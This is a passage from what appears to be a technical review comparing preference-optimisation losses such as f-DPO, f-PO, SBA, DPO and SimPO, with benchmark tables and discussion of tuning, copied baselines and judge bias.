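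On Reddit summaries, f-PO led EXO by 61.5% to 55.0% when both trained on ordinary pairs, but EXO led by 64.0% to 60.0% when both trained on reward-model scores. The best divergence may depend on whether the labels are hard or soft, as the theory suggests, but with 100 judged prompts per result, these differences could also be noise.

### The original f-DPO experiments

Wang and colleagues tested f-DPO first on film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. f-DPO achieved more reward than the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO for the same divergence from the reference model, even though PPO trained on the classifier's true score. Reverse KL gave the lowest entropy, forward KL the highest, and Jensen-Shannon fell between them.

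On HH-RLHF, again with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, they reported accuracy instead of a win rate. Accuracy here appears to be the share of held-out pairs in which the model's implicit reward was higher for the chosen response, so it measures how well the model ranks existing text rather than how well it writes.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 |
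| Jensen-Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 |
| Alpha-divergence, α = 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.849 |
| Alpha-divergence, α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 |
| Alpha-divergence, α = 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.839 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 |

(The entropies are on a different scale from those of Kim and colleagues, so only the order within each table is meaningful.)

Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests a test on 256 pairs. If so, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon differ by one pair, while forward KL scores 33 pairs below reverse KL. The differences in variety are also small until the penalty moves well towards forward KL.

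Accuracy did not predict which model's answers a judge would prefer. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 preferred the Jensen-Shannon model to the reverse KL model, although the reverse KL model was more accurate in the table. Kim and colleagues likewise found that Jensen-Shannon f-DPO had a higher win rate than DPO against the preferred response, though DPO did slightly better against the starting model. Forward KL ranked last among the f-DPO penalties in both tests.

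### Larger models and the weight of the data

Han's and Kim's groups also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and reported length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. They took the scores of most rival losses from Meng and colleagues, who had published two sets of results for this model. Both sets use UltraFeedback prompts and responses generated by the Llama model. The newer set uses labels from a reward model called ArmoRM.

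| Loss | Older preference set | Newer preference set |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| KTO | 33.1% | 34.1% |
| IPO | 35.6% | 46.8% |
| DPO | 40.3% | 48.2% |
| SimPO | 44.7% | 53.7% |
| f-PO | 45.3% | – |
| SBA | – | 55.9% |

Switching from the older preference set to the newer one raised DPO's score by 7.9 points, IPO's by 11.2 and SimPO's by 9.0. The largest gain from changing the divergence was 2.2 points, SBA's lead over SimPO, while f-PO led SimPO by 0.6. IPO was one of the weaker losses on the older set, but it scored higher on the newer set than f-PO did on the older one.

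f-PO may not belong in that column. Kim and colleagues state that f-PO used the older set, but Han and colleagues name the newer one in their appendix. If the appendix is right, f-PO's 0.6-point lead came from comparing it with a SimPO model trained on the older set, and a fair comparison, with SimPO also trained on the newer set, would put f-PO 8.4 points behind.

f-PO was also ahead of SimPO in the other three settings that Han's group tried, by 0.8 to 2.2 points on AlpacaEval 2. Its clearest win was on Arena-Hard, where the version trained from the Llama 3 base model scored 28.2% and SimPO 23.4%. It also had the higher average on a set of six knowledge and reasoning tests, by 1.4 points with one model and 2.0 with another. But they reported the best result over a range of $\alpha$ values, and SimPO's scores came from the earlier paper.

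SBA's results on Arena-Hard are less decisive. With the Llama model, it scored 38.0%, but the 95% interval (35.5% to 39.7%) includes SimPO's 36.5%. With Mistral 7B, SBA and f-PO had the same score on AlpacaEval 2 (23.7%) and almost the same score on Arena-Hard (16.9% and 16.8%), although the theoretical reasons for expecting an improvement are different for each.

The benchmark versions of f-PO and SBA also test something narrower than distribution matching, because both used SimPO's score instead of DPO's log-ratio and so had no RLHF target policy to match. Kim and colleagues did test SBA with DPO's log-ratio on Mistral 7B, where it scored 19.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15.1% for DPO. That comparison is closer to the theory, but its DPO score also came from Meng and colleagues.

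### When someone else does the tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of copied baselines in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, an independent comparison in which they tuned eight losses that other researchers had proposed. For most of the losses, they tried at least six values of $\beta$ and up to four learning rates on each task. The whole project took about 651 days of A100 GPU time.

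Four of the losses are pairwise: DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO. ORPO compares the odds of generating each response and needs no reference model. The other four (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT), which the paper calls "pointwise", have separate terms for the chosen and rejected responses. The distinction between pairwise and pointwise losses overlaps with the one between pairwise and distribution-matching losses, but they are not the same. APO-Zero has the same form as the simplified KTO loss, which Haldar and colleagues interpret as an estimate of the total variation between chosen and rejected responses.

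The next table gives win rates against the dataset's summaries of Reddit posts for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Arena-Hard scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and average accuracy on six mathematics tests for two Qwen2.5 models. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested forward KL f-DPO only on mathematics.

| Loss | Summaries, 3B | Arena-Hard, 8B | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
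| DPO | 91.2% | 19.0% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| IPO | 91.4% | 19.1% | 30.0% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | 91.6% | 21.5% | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | 90.2% | 20.9% | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | 92.6% | 17.3% | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| NCA | 91.8% | 15.1% | 28.6% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4% | 15.2% | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | 87.2% | 13.5% | 29.0% | 30.8% |
| f-DPO, forward KL | – | – | 26.7% | 28.4% |

On summaries, seven of the eight losses scored within 2.4 points of each other. On Arena-Hard, SimPO's lead over DPO is uncertain because the 95% intervals are almost two points either way. On mathematics, DPO scored higher than SimPO. Both comparisons matter for f-PO and SBA because their best benchmark results depend on SimPO's score.

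The pairwise losses all beat the pointwise ones on Arena-Hard and on mathematics at 14 billion parameters. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, so this would happen by chance about once in 70 times on a given test. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity on moving the scores of both responses to a prompt up or down together, which can lower a pointwise loss but doesn't affect a pairwise one. This would explain why the gap is clearest on tasks of intermediate difficulty, since an easy task leaves capacity to spare and neither kind of loss gets far on a very hard one. They supported this explanation with a toy network and limit the claim to training on a fixed dataset.

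Forward KL might have lost the Pythia test only because $\beta=0.1$ did not suit it, but it also lost to DPO on mathematics after $\beta$ was tuned. Its best $\beta$ there was indeed much smaller, at 0.005, and it still trailed DPO by 3.4 points with the smaller model and 4.4 with the larger. Fewer combinations of settings were tried for forward KL than for DPO (12 and 6, against 24), but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The standard deviations over four random seeds were below half a point, although the seeds seem to have varied the sampled answers, not the training. A forward KL penalty has now done worse than DPO in tests by three separate groups.

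### How much tuning can change a ranking

DPO's best $\beta$ ranged from 0.003 to 0.1 across these tasks, so a comparison that uses the same $\beta$ for every loss, as the Pythia test did, partly measures which losses suit that value.

For Mistral 7B, Meng and colleagues reported that DPO scored 15.1% on AlpacaEval 2, and the f-PO and Bregman papers both copied this figure. Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same two datasets and found that every pairwise loss, including DPO, beat every pointwise loss on this measure. Some pointwise losses scored above 22%, so tuned DPO did too. That is higher than SBA with DPO's log-ratio (19.1%) and close to the best results of f-PO and SBA with SimPO's score (23.7%). The starting models and sampling settings were not identical, but much of the reported advantage over DPO may come from poor tuning of the DPO baseline.

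The effect was larger still for ASFT, whose original version has no $\beta$. Adding and tuning one raised the win rate on summaries by 43.4 points, to the 87.2% in the table.

If researchers choose settings by benchmark score and then report that same score, it is usually too high because it is the best of many noisy results. Gorbatovski and colleagues also averaged the three best settings for each loss, and with the 8-billion-parameter model every pairwise loss still beat every pointwise one on AlpacaEval 2. No one has run an equivalent check on f-PO or SBA, and a loss with an extra parameter to tune has more chances of a lucky result than DPO.

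### Judges, model size and missing measurements

These rankings depend on some version of GPT-4 as the judge, except on the mathematics tests and the automatic benchmarks. Swapping the order of the answers controls for a judge's bias towards whichever comes first, but not for its other biases. Kim and colleagues published a sample conversation about what to do when a foreigner's accent is impossible to understand. The SBA model's suggestions included asking "the person in charge of the foreign country in question". GPT-4 rated this answer above the dataset's sensible advice in both orders, because it offered a wider range of solutions.

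Win rates from different papers are not comparable, even when the task has the same name. Han and colleagues reported a win rate of 30.5% for DPO against the Reddit dataset's summaries, Kim and colleagues reported 47.0%, and Gorbatovski and colleagues reported 91.2%. Their models, judges and tuning all differed. The spread across the three papers is far wider than the gap between the best and worst loss within any one of them.

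The largest model in these comparisons has 14 billion parameters, and most of the evidence on f-divergences comes from a model with 2.8 billion. A larger model may fit its target more closely, which should make the choice of Bregman loss matter less, but not the choice of f-DPO penalty.

Few of the published scores include a measure of how much results vary between training runs. The main tables for f-DPO and f-PO have no error bars. Kim and colleagues plot standard deviations for the dialogue test in an appendix, but their main table lists win rates without them. The confidence intervals on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard reflect the limited number of prompts, so a loss could still look better because of a lucky training run.

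Output diversity is the least tested property. None of the benchmark results for f-PO, SBA or the eight independently tuned losses includes a measure of it. The evidence in these papers that a loss can raise win rate and diversity together comes from experiments on Pythia-2.8B and GPT-J.
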